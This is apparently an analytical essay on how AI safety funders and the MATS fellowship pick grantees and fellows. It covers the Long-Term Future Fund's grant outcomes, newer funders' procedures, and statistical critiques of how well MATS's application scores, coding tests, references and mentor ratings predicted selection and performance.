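| Fell short of hopes | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Little information found | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
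| All evaluated grants | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, were thus at least as successful as expected. That share falls to 39% if the five excluded grants are added to the total, and to 41% if the 23 are weighted by money. Sempere summarizes the result as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which doesn't quite match his table. He found this rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the Fund was taking the right amount of risk.

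Any success rate for the 23 grants is uncertain because six of them had very little information available. The rate would be 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. These six grants were also larger than the rest, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000. Sempere first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

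A search of this kind therefore partly measures how visible a grantee's work is. This is a problem for testing the Fund's signals, because Habryka valued public writing on LessWrong and Sempere looked for results there. Someone who posts often before a grant will probably post often afterwards, and will be easier to count as a success than someone who rarely posts. Public writing could seem to predict good research even if it only predicted more posts.

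His categories are also relative to expectations, so a modest project that went well could score higher than an ambitious one that achieved more but fell short of its aims. He was the only evaluator, so nobody can estimate how reliable his ratings are.

His clearest observation about signals is that grantees seemed to do significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they applied to do, though he gives no figures. This suggests that people could first pursue a direction unpaid, show that they can do it, and then get funding, but he says that this path has drawbacks. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing. Experience of similar work is also mostly evidence that someone can finish a project, and the questions they choose may still not be worth asking.

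Sempere published only two of his individual evaluations, and neither concerns a research grant. One is about Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment and received $39,000. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere judged the grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the viewers went on to become researchers or donors. The other is about a community centre in Moscow. He judged it as successful as expected, relying partly on its organizer's own account. He kept the rest private because he thought a mistaken public judgment could harm a grantee disproportionately.

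That was considerate, but it means outsiders can't match the reasons for each grant with its result. They can't tell from the published table whether researchers whom Zhu found interesting to talk to did better than those with strong recommendations. Even the full set of results could not show whether the Fund chose well, because Sempere did not follow up on the roughly three-quarters of applicants it turned down in April 2019. He was surprised that neither the Fund nor a large donor had already done a similar check.

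### What funders check now

Some of the Fund's former managers continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). Its criteria, listed in *Our grantmaking process*, include a clear account of how the work would reduce AI risk and a record of valuable work, preferably in a related area. ARM Fund also welcomes people with no AI safety experience if they have "other signals" that they may do great work, but it doesn't specify which signals.

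One ARM Fund manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. Averaging should reduce noise, but less than if the managers scored independently, because they read their colleague's assessment first. Collecting scores before sharing the assessment would make them independent without extra work.

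An average also favours proposals that nobody dislikes. If two managers give a proposal 5 and a third gives it −2, its average of 2.7 puts it below one that all three rate 3. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers ran into this problem in April 2019. Habryka thought their first voting system rewarded ideas that everyone found vaguely good and nobody was excited about. Partway through the round, they switched to a system in which each manager could direct 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed a grant. The switch made almost no difference, adding one grant and removing another.

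Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder. Its *Career development and transition funding* programme, for people entering the field, asks applicants for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a rough budget, a CV, academic transcripts and answers to a few other questions. The funder may also hold a short interview or consult outside advisers. In May 2026 it began several weeks of evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs similar grants. Coefficient Giving looks for people who have engaged deeply with catastrophic risks, and for evidence that they have thought critically and in some detail about how their plans would help.

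In 250 words, an applicant can name a question and give a reason for it, but has little room to defend it against alternatives. The applicant may also soon change plans. One grantee the funder presents as a success planned to work through introductory projects on subjects such as interpretability, then took an internship in biosecurity and now works in that field full-time. Judging him by the research questions in his application would have missed the purpose of the grant. The funder's four published examples are all success stories, so they can't show which parts of an application predict success.

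Coefficient Giving does not include references in its list of materials, but they can matter a great deal elsewhere. Tom Barnes, who has evaluated grant applications, considers leaving them out a common mistake, because he may be unable to verify an applicant's claims without an outsider to contact. He would also rather applicants plainly admit that they have no record in a new area than fill a page with irrelevant achievements.

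Some funders partly choose the research problems themselves. In a call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy described 21 research areas and said it would prioritize applications within them, though it expected to fund some others. An applicant who picks an area from the list has shown less independent judgment than one who arrives at the same problem alone, but the funder also relies less on that judgment. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in the call that the list leans towards areas its grant evaluators know. A researcher with unusually good taste who works outside the list might therefore find it harder to get a grant than a competent researcher who follows it.

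Public funding is now available too, mostly in larger grants. The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and others, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of around £450,000 per project, with a maximum of £1 million. The Long-Term Future Fund's research grants in April 2019 averaged $30,000. A funder can afford to risk $30,000 on someone it knows little about, but the cost of ten hours of vetting is a much larger share of a grant that size.

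The lack of time that Habryka described in 2019 persists. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post for the funder Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years. According to the post, most of that money is held up because very few people can find and vet projects.

Habryka's own answer is Lightcone Commons, a platform he launched in 2026 with an expected $15–25 million to distribute in its first round, including about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Applicants describe their work, the people involved and their plans for the money. Staff give each application initial ratings of one to five stars. Evaluators then rank the projects they would fund, without a fixed rubric, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how far. To help funders decide, the evaluators write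 about their own taste and strategy. This lets donors who can't judge a newcomer's taste rely on an evaluator whose taste they believe they can judge.

Choosing evaluators may be easier than choosing applicants, since evaluators have longer records, but many of the old difficulties remain. Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except those whom funders bring. The platform is meant to attract thousands of applications, and new evaluators are asked for at least 40 to 50 hours. Fifty hours spread evenly over 1,000 applications is three minutes each, whereas Habryka had thought that one unknown applicant required five to ten extra hours. Evaluators can specialize and use AI tools, but they will still have to decide quickly which applicants to look at closely, and a familiar name may well attract attention.

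The platform also lets some people make small grants without waiting for the round. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the evaluators later award it money, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors whose choices the evaluators approve of can therefore keep giving, and the platform encourages funders to increase the budgets of those whose grants turn out to be highly valuable. This gives grantors a track record, but repayment depends on whether evaluators like the project a few months later, which is often too soon to see research results. A grantor can therefore do well by predicting the evaluators' opinions. A recent round, for which the funding platform Manifund handled the payments, looked for grantmakers among the people commenting on projects. It reserved $100,000 for those who left the best comments, to give away as they saw fit.

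The managers who closed the Long-Term Future Fund did not want to pass on its name. One of them wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the Fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, so a new team using the name would have a reputation it had not earned. The same manager doubted that full-time grantmakers could develop deep views of their own. They spend little time on research or building organizations, which makes it hard for them to back ideas that others overlook or consider low-status. The Fund had therefore relied on part-time grantmakers who also did such work. A reader of the announcement added that conflicts of interest would persist on Lightcone Commons, because the field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

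Unlike the old fund, the successor employs a full-time team, as some critics had wanted in 2019. It typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, and accepts applications at any time. The team has promised quarterly reports explaining some of its grants, the first before the end of 2026, and has asked donors to judge it by those reports. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a page for donors, does not extend the charity's favourable 2023 view of the old fund to the new one. The charity plans to evaluate the new fund once it has a record of grants, most likely in early 2027. For now, the one point it counts in the new fund's favour is that the outgoing managers gave the fund roughly $1 million that they could have granted themselves.

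## What application data predicted in the MATS fellowship

MATS has more systematic data than the Long-Term Future Fund. Thousands of people fill in the same MATS application form, many take the same tests, and mentors later rate the applicants who get in. The fund's managers judged each applicant on different evidence, and nobody rated their grantees on a common scale.

An unsigned public website, dated May 10, 2026, analyses these data. Its stated purpose is to evaluate how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows and to inform the next round. Its 31 analyses draw on application records and mentor ratings that only the programme would hold.

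The site's tables are more reliable than its commentary. According to one passage, applicants in the top tenth by score have a 60–70% chance of appealing to a stream (the mentor or group of mentors who would take them). But the table shows only 97 successful applicants among the 338 people in the top fifth. Even if all 97 were among the roughly 169 people in the top tenth, the rate would be 57%.

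### The summer 2026 selection

In most earlier rounds, each stream reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026, MATS first reviewed everyone centrally. Applicants described their background and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then graded the remaining applications against rubrics, and the best went on to apply to particular streams. Each stream ranked the people it wanted, sometimes after an interview or a work trial. The numbers come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

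| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

About three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems. For them, the language model's grades went into a single score from 0 to 4:

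score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Before adding up the total score, MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant.

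An applicant with a 3 on everything would therefore score 3.0 with directly relevant experience but 2.4 with distant experience. The 0.6-point loss is more than twice the 0.28 points a perfect mathematics grade could add. The rule makes sense for a mentor who needs someone productive within twelve weeks, but it disadvantages people moving in from other fields, whom Asya Bergal considered some of the Long-Term Future Fund's most valuable grantees.

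MATS chose the weights in its original formula by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* instead used a statistical model to find the weights that best predicted which applicants the streams ranked. Research skills got 57% of the weight and machine learning engineering got none. The new weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, and the real gain is probably smaller because they were tested on the same 480 people used to fit them. Weighting all five grades equally did as well as the original formula.

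### How well the score predicted selection

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether any stream ranked an applicant, across all 1,683 empirical applicants. Among the 791 who went on to apply to streams, the AUC was 0.68 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.72).

Range restriction explains much of the gap, since the cut removed most of the low scorers. The higher figure is also partly circular, because it counts the other 892 applicants as rejected by the streams when they never reached the streams, mostly because of their scores.

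The two AUCs imply that a ranked applicant outscored one of those 892 people about 93% of the time, but outscored an unranked applicant from the smaller pool only 68% of the time. The 0.82 is the weighted average of these two rates. If the streams had reviewed everyone, they would probably have liked some of the low scorers, and the AUC would have been lower than 0.82.

Even an AUC of 0.68 may be too high. The table of stages shows only 638 empirical applicants reaching the streams, so the 791 may include people who had already failed the cut. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* covers 575 applicants with a recorded position in the final pool, and its figures imply an AUC of about 0.62. The streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2%, 28%, 16%, 26%, 28%, 35% and 38% of the applicants in each tenth, going from the lowest-scoring tenth to the highest.

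MATS concludes that almost nobody with a low score succeeds, and suggests automatically rejecting roughly the bottom 30–40%. The table doesn't support that, because a cut at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people whom the streams ranked, all of whom received an offer or a place on the waiting list. Some of these low scorers may have entered by special routes, such as a language model's recommendation for a particular stream. If so, their success would show that the score misses things other methods catch, which is also a reason not to reject people on the score alone.

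Streams look for different skills, which limits how well any single score could predict these choices. Interpretability streams, which study the inner workings of models, heavily weighted mathematics and research skills, while streams working on oversight of AI systems preferred software engineering and soft skills.

A stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI provided a check that did not depend on the streams' opinions, a five-hour research engineering task designed independently of MATS's rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the composite score correlated at 0.05 with the task result among the 87 people who completed it, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. These people had already passed several rounds of selection, and Small argues that correlations in such a group depend as much on how people got in as on what makes them good. For that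 reason, and because the task tested engineering, the result is weak evidence against the score.

### The coding test

Cohorts 7 to 9, the three before summer 2026, took the same commercial coding test, CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their results with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Applicants | Correlation with mentor ratings | Fellows |
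|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 499 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 894 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 924 | +0.02 | 71 |

The test predicted who got in fairly well, probably in part because reviewers could see the results. Among those who got in, people with higher test results did not receive better ratings. Each group is small, but the three correlations average about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.06, so a useful positive correlation among admitted fellows is unlikely.

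The test also did not predict research execution, the part of the rating closest to what it measures. The correlations were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04. Its correlations with mission alignment, roughly how far a fellow shares the programme's aims, were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. MATS describes the correlations with separate parts of the rating as inconsistent, but the three with mission alignment are all negative.

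Selection alone could produce that pattern, as in the simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, if reviewers admitted weak coders only when those applicants were unusually committed. The same trade-off could hide a real benefit of coding skill.

MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The data partly support this. Among people who are otherwise good enough to get in, a higher score is no reason to expect better work, but the data don't show what would happen if MATS admitted people who can barely program. Researchers have had the same argument about the GRE, the American test for graduate applicants. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that several well-known studies took place in highly selective programmes, where almost nobody had a low score, so they can't show how low scorers would have done.

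The best remedy is to collect the scores but keep them out of the decision. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied a biomedical programme that did this. They found no association between scores and success in graduate school, even though the students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. In the psychology programme that ignored the GRE, scores correlated strongly with grades in courses such as statistics. A test may predict coursework well and research badly, so a funder would have to run this experiment with its own test and outcome measure.

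In summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 people who had missed the normal cut but had excellent coding results. Streams ranked five of them, and none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced normally. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes from this that the route clearly added value. But the low scorers had an average score of 0.06 out of 4, while the strong coders averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for the whole pool. The fairer comparison is with the whole pool, of whom streams ranked 19%. They ranked 36% of the strong coders, with an interval from 16% to 61%, so the difference could be chance.

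MATS still uses coding tests. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it lists a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for empirical applicants who reach that stage, and a 20-minute reasoning test for everyone. The older results may not apply to the new assessment, partly because AI keeps changing what such tests measure. Drawing on experience with a hiring test at Anthropic, Hume argues in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that a task that separates people well today may soon be trivial for models.

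### How much the applications explained

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, counts of skills and, for cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' grades for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. The best weighted combinations accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings (R²). MATS summarizes these results as less than 25%, although two of the three are higher.

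Figures like these run high in small samples, because the method picks whichever weights happen to fit the people at hand. With two people and one predictor, a straight line always passes through both points, and R² is 1 even if the predictor is shoe size. With n people and k useless predictors, the average R² is k / (n − 1). A standard adjustment removes the expected effect of this overfitting:

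adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

The models had about five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for the other two, which gives roughly these values:

| Cohort | Fellows | R² | Average R² from useless predictors | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The cohort 7 applications thus explained no more than random numbers would have. The cohort 8 applications explained more than chance can easily account for, but the cohort 9 result could still be luck. Reviewers' grades were available only for cohorts 8 and 9, which may be why those applications explained more.

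A separate comparison, in MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, supports the same conclusion. Reviewers' four grades alone had an R² of 0.16 in cohort 8 and 0.18 in cohort 9, while counts of skills that a language model extracted from the same applications had R² values of 0.05 and 0.06. After adjustment, the grades explained about 12% of the variation in both cohorts and the counts about 1%. The counts are a much cruder tool than the full score from summer 2026, so this doesn't show that people grade applications better than language models do. The full score removed most of the applicants, but when the analysis appeared, nobody had checked it against anyone's performance in the fellowship. MATS had not tried it on earlier cohorts, and the summer fellows had no ratings yet.

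An adjusted R² of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which is respectable given that the fellows had already passed selection and mentors' ratings are noisy.

### Programmes attended and views about risk

Applicants' involvement in AI safety, such as taking courses and joining short programmes, barely predicted whether a MATS stream ranked them. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports an AUC of 0.53 for the amount of involvement, where 0.5 is chance. The number of years people had spent on AI safety did somewhat better, at 0.60, but only about half of applicants gave a usable answer. Many newcomers take these courses and programmes to show that they are serious about AI safety, and MATS itself advises applicants to join research programmes and technical boot camps and to publish their findings.

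The measure counts the kinds of involvement an applicant ticked on a form, so a weekend course can count as much as a research fellowship. A fault in the form also mixed up the follow-up questions about which programmes people had attended. The result therefore doesn't show that the programmes are worthless, but a funder can learn little from a long list of them unless the applicant can show what they produced there. The result also suggests that applicants gained little advantage merely from having been through the field's institutions, although knowing a particular mentor may still have helped. The site's separate results on references are more favourable to applicants with links to AI safety organizations.

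Applicants' views about risk predicted selection better. MATS asked everyone to rank a set of AI risks and scored their answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with a reference order. The score predicted selection with an AUC of 0.65. Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the bottom fifth of scores and 15.1% of those in the top fifth. Among empirical applicants who applied to streams, the AUC was still 0.61, so the score also predicted selection after the early cuts.

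Agreement with the reference order could reflect judgment or conformity. MATS introduced the question to find out whether people work on AI safety for the right reasons, which concerns motivation more than skill. The site gives no author or justification for the reference order. If the order is roughly right, someone who reproduces it may understand which problems matter, which is part of good problem choice. But an applicant could also have read the same essays as the mentors, or guessed what MATS wanted to hear. The mentors would probably find the applicant congenial in all of these cases, so the AUC probably wouldn't distinguish between them.

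The outcome measure cannot separate these explanations, because the people who make the selections probably share many of the views reflected in the reference order. Mentors' ratings would help only a little, since mentors could also favour like-minded fellows. A better test would ask applicants to defend their rankings and have graders score the reasoning without seeing the rankings. If applicants who argued well for unusual rankings later did research as good as that of applicants who argued well for conventional ones, the agreement score would mostly reflect conformity.

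Experienced researchers also disagree about importance, as the TASTE discussions showed, so it may be unreasonable to expect a single correct order. Ranking broad risks is also a much less specific task than choosing a research question. Tomas might have scored 95 even though he chose to measure how often outdated models refuse harmful requests.

### Combining weak signals

If several weak signals each capture something different, together they should predict more than any one of them. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* tested a simple version of this idea on the 791 empirical applicants. It counted how many of each applicant's five results were above the median: the overall score, the coding test, agreement about risks, the amount of AI safety involvement and a test of research taste.

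| Results above the median | Applicants | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 9% |
| 1 | 195 | 9% |
| 2 | 246 | 17% |
| 3 | 161 | 22% |
| 4 | 74 | 36% |
| 5 | 24 | 67% |

The impressive successes in the top row come from a group of only 24 people. Over the whole pool, the count had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.678 for the overall score alone. The comparison also favored the count, because the count partly recorded who had taken the taste test. About half of the applicants had not taken it, and the analysis treated their missing results as not above the median. Test-takers were more than twice as likely as others to appeal to a stream.

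Counting also discards information, since someone just above the median gets the same credit as someone at the top. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* avoids this by adding the full results to the score, one signal at a time. The taste test raised the AUC by up to 0.05, agreement about risks raised it by 0.03, and the coding test raised it by 0.01. The involvement count added nothing, and the intervals for all four signals included zero.

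Still, the other signals may matter when they contradict the score. Streams ranked 18.2% of applicants with a below-median score but at least two other good results, and 16.5% of those with an above-median score but at most one other good result. These rates are practically equal, although MATS describes the first group as having a small chance and the second as still likely to succeed. A funder that used the score alone would have preferred the second group, which streams ranked slightly less often.

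### No measure of problem choice

None of these results shows whether an applicant chooses good problems. When a stream's mentors rank an applicant, they are choosing someone to work on their own research agenda, and they may prefer a quick programmer to someone who asks better questions. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, mentors later rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, and the four ratings tend to rise and fall together. A fellow who executes a mentor's idea very well could get top ratings on all four.

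MATS mentors rated fellows on research taste in summer 2023, but taste isn't one of the four ratings in the 2026 analysis. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, lists taste as one of three qualities that the programme selects for and develops, alongside depth and breadth of knowledge. It defines taste as good judgment about research direction and strategy, including which assumptions to question and when to abandon a line of research.

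The nearest substitute in the data is the grade for the research plan each fellow writes during the programme. In 2023 the plan had to name a risk from AI, explain how the research would reduce it and set out a project. One staff member and seven former fellows graded the plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between the grades and mentors' ratings in cohorts 7 to 9. The grades had almost no relation to later publications either.

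MATS concludes that plan grades are a poor proxy for mentors' ratings, and that the ratings are the cleaner measure of how well a fellow did. The grades could still be useful to a funder interested in problem choice, because they may capture something that mentors don't rate, but they may also be mostly noise. Having two people grade each plan independently would help show which is true, since noise would not make the graders agree.

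Even a reliable grade of a fellow's research plan would partly reflect the mentor's influence. In summer 2023, only about a quarter of fellows reported total control over their research direction, and another quarter chose from a list or received a project. MATS could test which parts of the application predicted plan grades among fellows with full control. If a quarter of today's roughly 120 fellows had that control, MATS would need about three cohorts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

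## Endorsements from mentors and referees

When a former fellow applies for a grant, the obvious referee is the mentor who supervised them. The mentor has seen weeks of experiments, wrong turns and drafts, and how the fellow reacted to bad results, most of which the funder will never see. A funder who reads only the finished paper can't tell whether the fellow spotted the main flaw early or the mentor had to point it out repeatedly.

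Most of what the mentor saw, however, happened after someone had chosen the research question. The mentor can report whether the fellow picked sensible experiments and dropped a failing approach in time, which is evidence of taste in the wide sense, but can say little about problem choice unless the fellow had a real choice of problem.

### The chain of trust

In a post about its winter 2024–25 cohort, written mainly by Daniel Filan, MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which it selects advisors, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select their own projects. MATS staff oversee every step but don't claim expertise in every branch of AI safety. MATS published the procedure so that funders could trust it without seeing what any advisor had said about a particular mentor.

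For that cohort, 87 would-be mentors asked for about 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to have room for 80. It listed about 100 possible advisors and invited around 30, of whom 12 were available and took part. These advisors came from research non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. Most concentrated on mentor applicants in their own area, and the median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted mentors who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied.

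If the advisors agreed about mentors only as well as the Norwegian reviewers agreed about grant applications, the average of four ratings would have a reliability between 0.47 and 0.62. The advisors may well have agreed more, because would-be mentors have longer records. But in a small field, some of that agreement would come from reputations all the advisors had heard about.

The chain also narrows the choice of problem before any fellow arrives. MATS and its advisors decide which research areas will have places when they choose mentors. For winter 2024–25 they accepted relatively few mentors in interpretability and relatively many in evaluations or in the oversight and control of AI systems. Each mentor then picks fellows, usually with an agenda already in mind, which limits the problems a fellow can choose. A mentor who assigns a fully specified project never sees the fellow choose a problem,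 and one who offers a list of five sees a single choice among questions the mentor already liked.

Some mentors may not want fellows to choose their own research problems. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 post by MATS leader Ryan Kidd, a critic named Jeremy accused the programme of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd answered that the complaint concerned two mentors. He thought both did important research, but one had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. A strong reference from such a mentor could be accurate but cover only the fellow's engineering.

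Kidd added that MATS had consulted its mentor selection committee, which included experts in the two mentors' field, and had looked at feedback from past fellows. Jeremy called MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had seen, but he didn't accept that deferring to a committee excused getting research priorities wrong. He did credit MATS staff for being willing to defend their priorities directly. A funder who relies on this chain of endorsements defers even further, to a mentor whom MATS trusts on the advice of people the funder can't identify.

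MATS keeps the advisors' names private because, as Kidd explained, it expected them to rate mentors more honestly if they didn't fear a public backlash. One reader of the chain-of-trust post replied that summary facts, such as how many advisors had worked at a large AI company, were nearly useless for judging the advisors, and wanted names so that somebody would be accountable. Privacy probably does make the ratings franker, but it means funders can't check the taste of the people at the start of the chain. At Lightcone Commons, by contrast, funders can read what the evaluators write about their own taste.

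### What references predicted at MATS

Applicants to the summer 2026 cohort could list up to two referees, and a language model sorted the referees into types by where they worked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares these types with the streams' choices. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares referee types with mentors' later ratings in cohort 9, the only cohort with data on both. The ratings are averages on a scale up to 10.

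| Where a referee worked | Ranked by a stream, with / without such a referee | Mean mentor rating, with / without | Fellows with such a referee (of 86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6% / 7.2% | 7.65 / 7.31 | 32 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3% / 7.1% | 7.18 / 7.67 | 40 |
| University, other science or engineering | 9.7% / 8.3% | 7.90 / 7.38 | 9 |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 10.3% / 8.4% | 7.44 / 7.44 | 10 |
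| AI industry | 10.2% / 8.3% | 7.19 / 7.52 | 21 |
| Government or policy organization | 12.2% / 8.3% | 7.30 / 7.45 | 5 |
| Other industry | 4.4% / 9.2% | 7.15 / 7.46 | 5 |

Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization were by far the most successful. The 7.2% success rate for everyone else is a little low because it includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom were cut early. Without them the rate rises to 8.9%, but the gap is still large. Having such a referee had an AUC of 0.57 among empirical applicants who reached the streams, and the figures for the full pool imply 0.58, so the early cuts explain little of the gap. Still, 140 of the 189 people the streams ranked had no such referee.

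The result is partly circular, since the streams' reviewers could read the references before they ranked anyone. A reviewer may have found the letter persuasive, recognized the referee's name, or noticed that the applicant had already worked in AI safety. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it uses only the referee's type of employer, not what the referee wrote. MATS describes the category as the easiest possible indicator to obtain of whether a person is "in the field", which is closer to social visibility than to taste.

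Mentors' ratings are a better check, but they show only a small difference. In cohort 9, mentors rated the 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization an average of 0.33 points higher than the other 54. Judging by their quartiles, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8.

Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning scored 0.49 points lower on average than those without one, even though having such a referee was associated with better chances of selection in summer 2026. The interval for this difference only just excludes zero, and with seven types of referee to compare, one such result could easily be due to chance. The difference also overlaps with the one for referees from safety organizations, because each fellow had at most two referees, and anyone who chose two machine learning professors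 had nobody from a safety organization.

For 59 of these fellows, MATS could also test whether the referee's employer helped predict mentors' ratings once central reviewers' grades of the application were taken into account. The grades alone explained 18% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and adding whether the referee worked at a safety organization explained no more. The motivation grade probably already reflected whatever the referee's employer could have shown. A funder who has read an application carefully should therefore give little extra weight to a referee's working at a familiar organization. The letter itself might still add a good deal, but MATS did not test this.

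### The halo effect

The four scores that a mentor gives each fellow largely follow one overall impression, a weakness that reference letters probably share. MATS found the weighted average of the four scores that captures the most variation between fellows. This general factor accounted for 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variation in cohorts 6 to 9.

Four unrelated ratings would give about 25%, and four identical ones would give 100%. When the ratings contribute about equally, as they did here, the share depends on the average correlation between them, ρ:

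share = (1 + 3ρ) / 4

The four cohorts' shares thus correspond to average correlations between 0.47 and 0.59. A second factor accounted for roughly another fifth of the variation, so mentors do draw some distinctions.

MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a general impression influences each separate judgment. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's fast, clean code may also rate their understanding of AI safety generously. But some people are good at several things, and one mentor's ratings aren't enough to tell whether that or a halo effect explains the scores. Testing this would require two mentors to rate each fellow independently. If one mentor's scores for execution predicted the other's scores for knowledge, the general factor would reflect something about the fellows. It would mostly reflect the mentors' impressions if the scores were correlated only within each mentor's own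 ratings.

Researchers have compared how bosses, colleagues and others in ordinary workplaces rate the same employee. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* reanalysed two large sets of such ratings and found that employees' general performance explained much less of the variation than researchers had believed, and that the group a rater belonged to explained much more. A fellow's mentor and collaborators might likewise give quite different accounts of the fellow.

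A referee who praises an applicant's execution, judgment and choice of questions may be reporting one good impression three times. Asking about specific events should help. For example, a funder could ask what question the applicant raised that the referee had not thought of, and what came of it. A referee with only a general good impression will struggle to answer.

Former fellows' accounts suggest that MATS gives people better access to referees. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* summarizes a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, who most often credited the programme with connections and a stronger résumé, ahead of direct improvements in skill. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that it over-represents engaged and successful alumni. People may also notice a useful introduction more easily than a gradual improvement in their judgment. But the winter 2023–24 cohort's results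 were similar, with MATS listing a lack of mentorship and collaborators among the career obstacles that shrank most during the programme. If the alumni are right, a former fellow will tend to have better references than an outsider with equally good taste.

### Kidd and Habryka on what mentors reward

If an endorsement mostly conveys a general impression, it matters what impresses mentors. Kidd argued about this at length with Oliver Habryka, the former Long-Term Future Fund manager, in the comments on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd had written that the field could grow quickly without losing quality because funders and selective programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, disagreed. He expected many of the people evaluators turned away to become adversaries and make every way of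 judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, he wrote, groups of capable people would try to worsen the field's judgment to get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants, though he might in time. Habryka was astonished, because he thought the median fellow had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. He said that by the end of a programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He conceded that recent fellows might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones, but said they contributed less to the field.

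Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was incorrect, noting that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The acceptance rate for mentors had fallen from 100% to 27%. Habryka answered that his theory predicted falling acceptance rates, since they meant that more people were trying to get through the filter.

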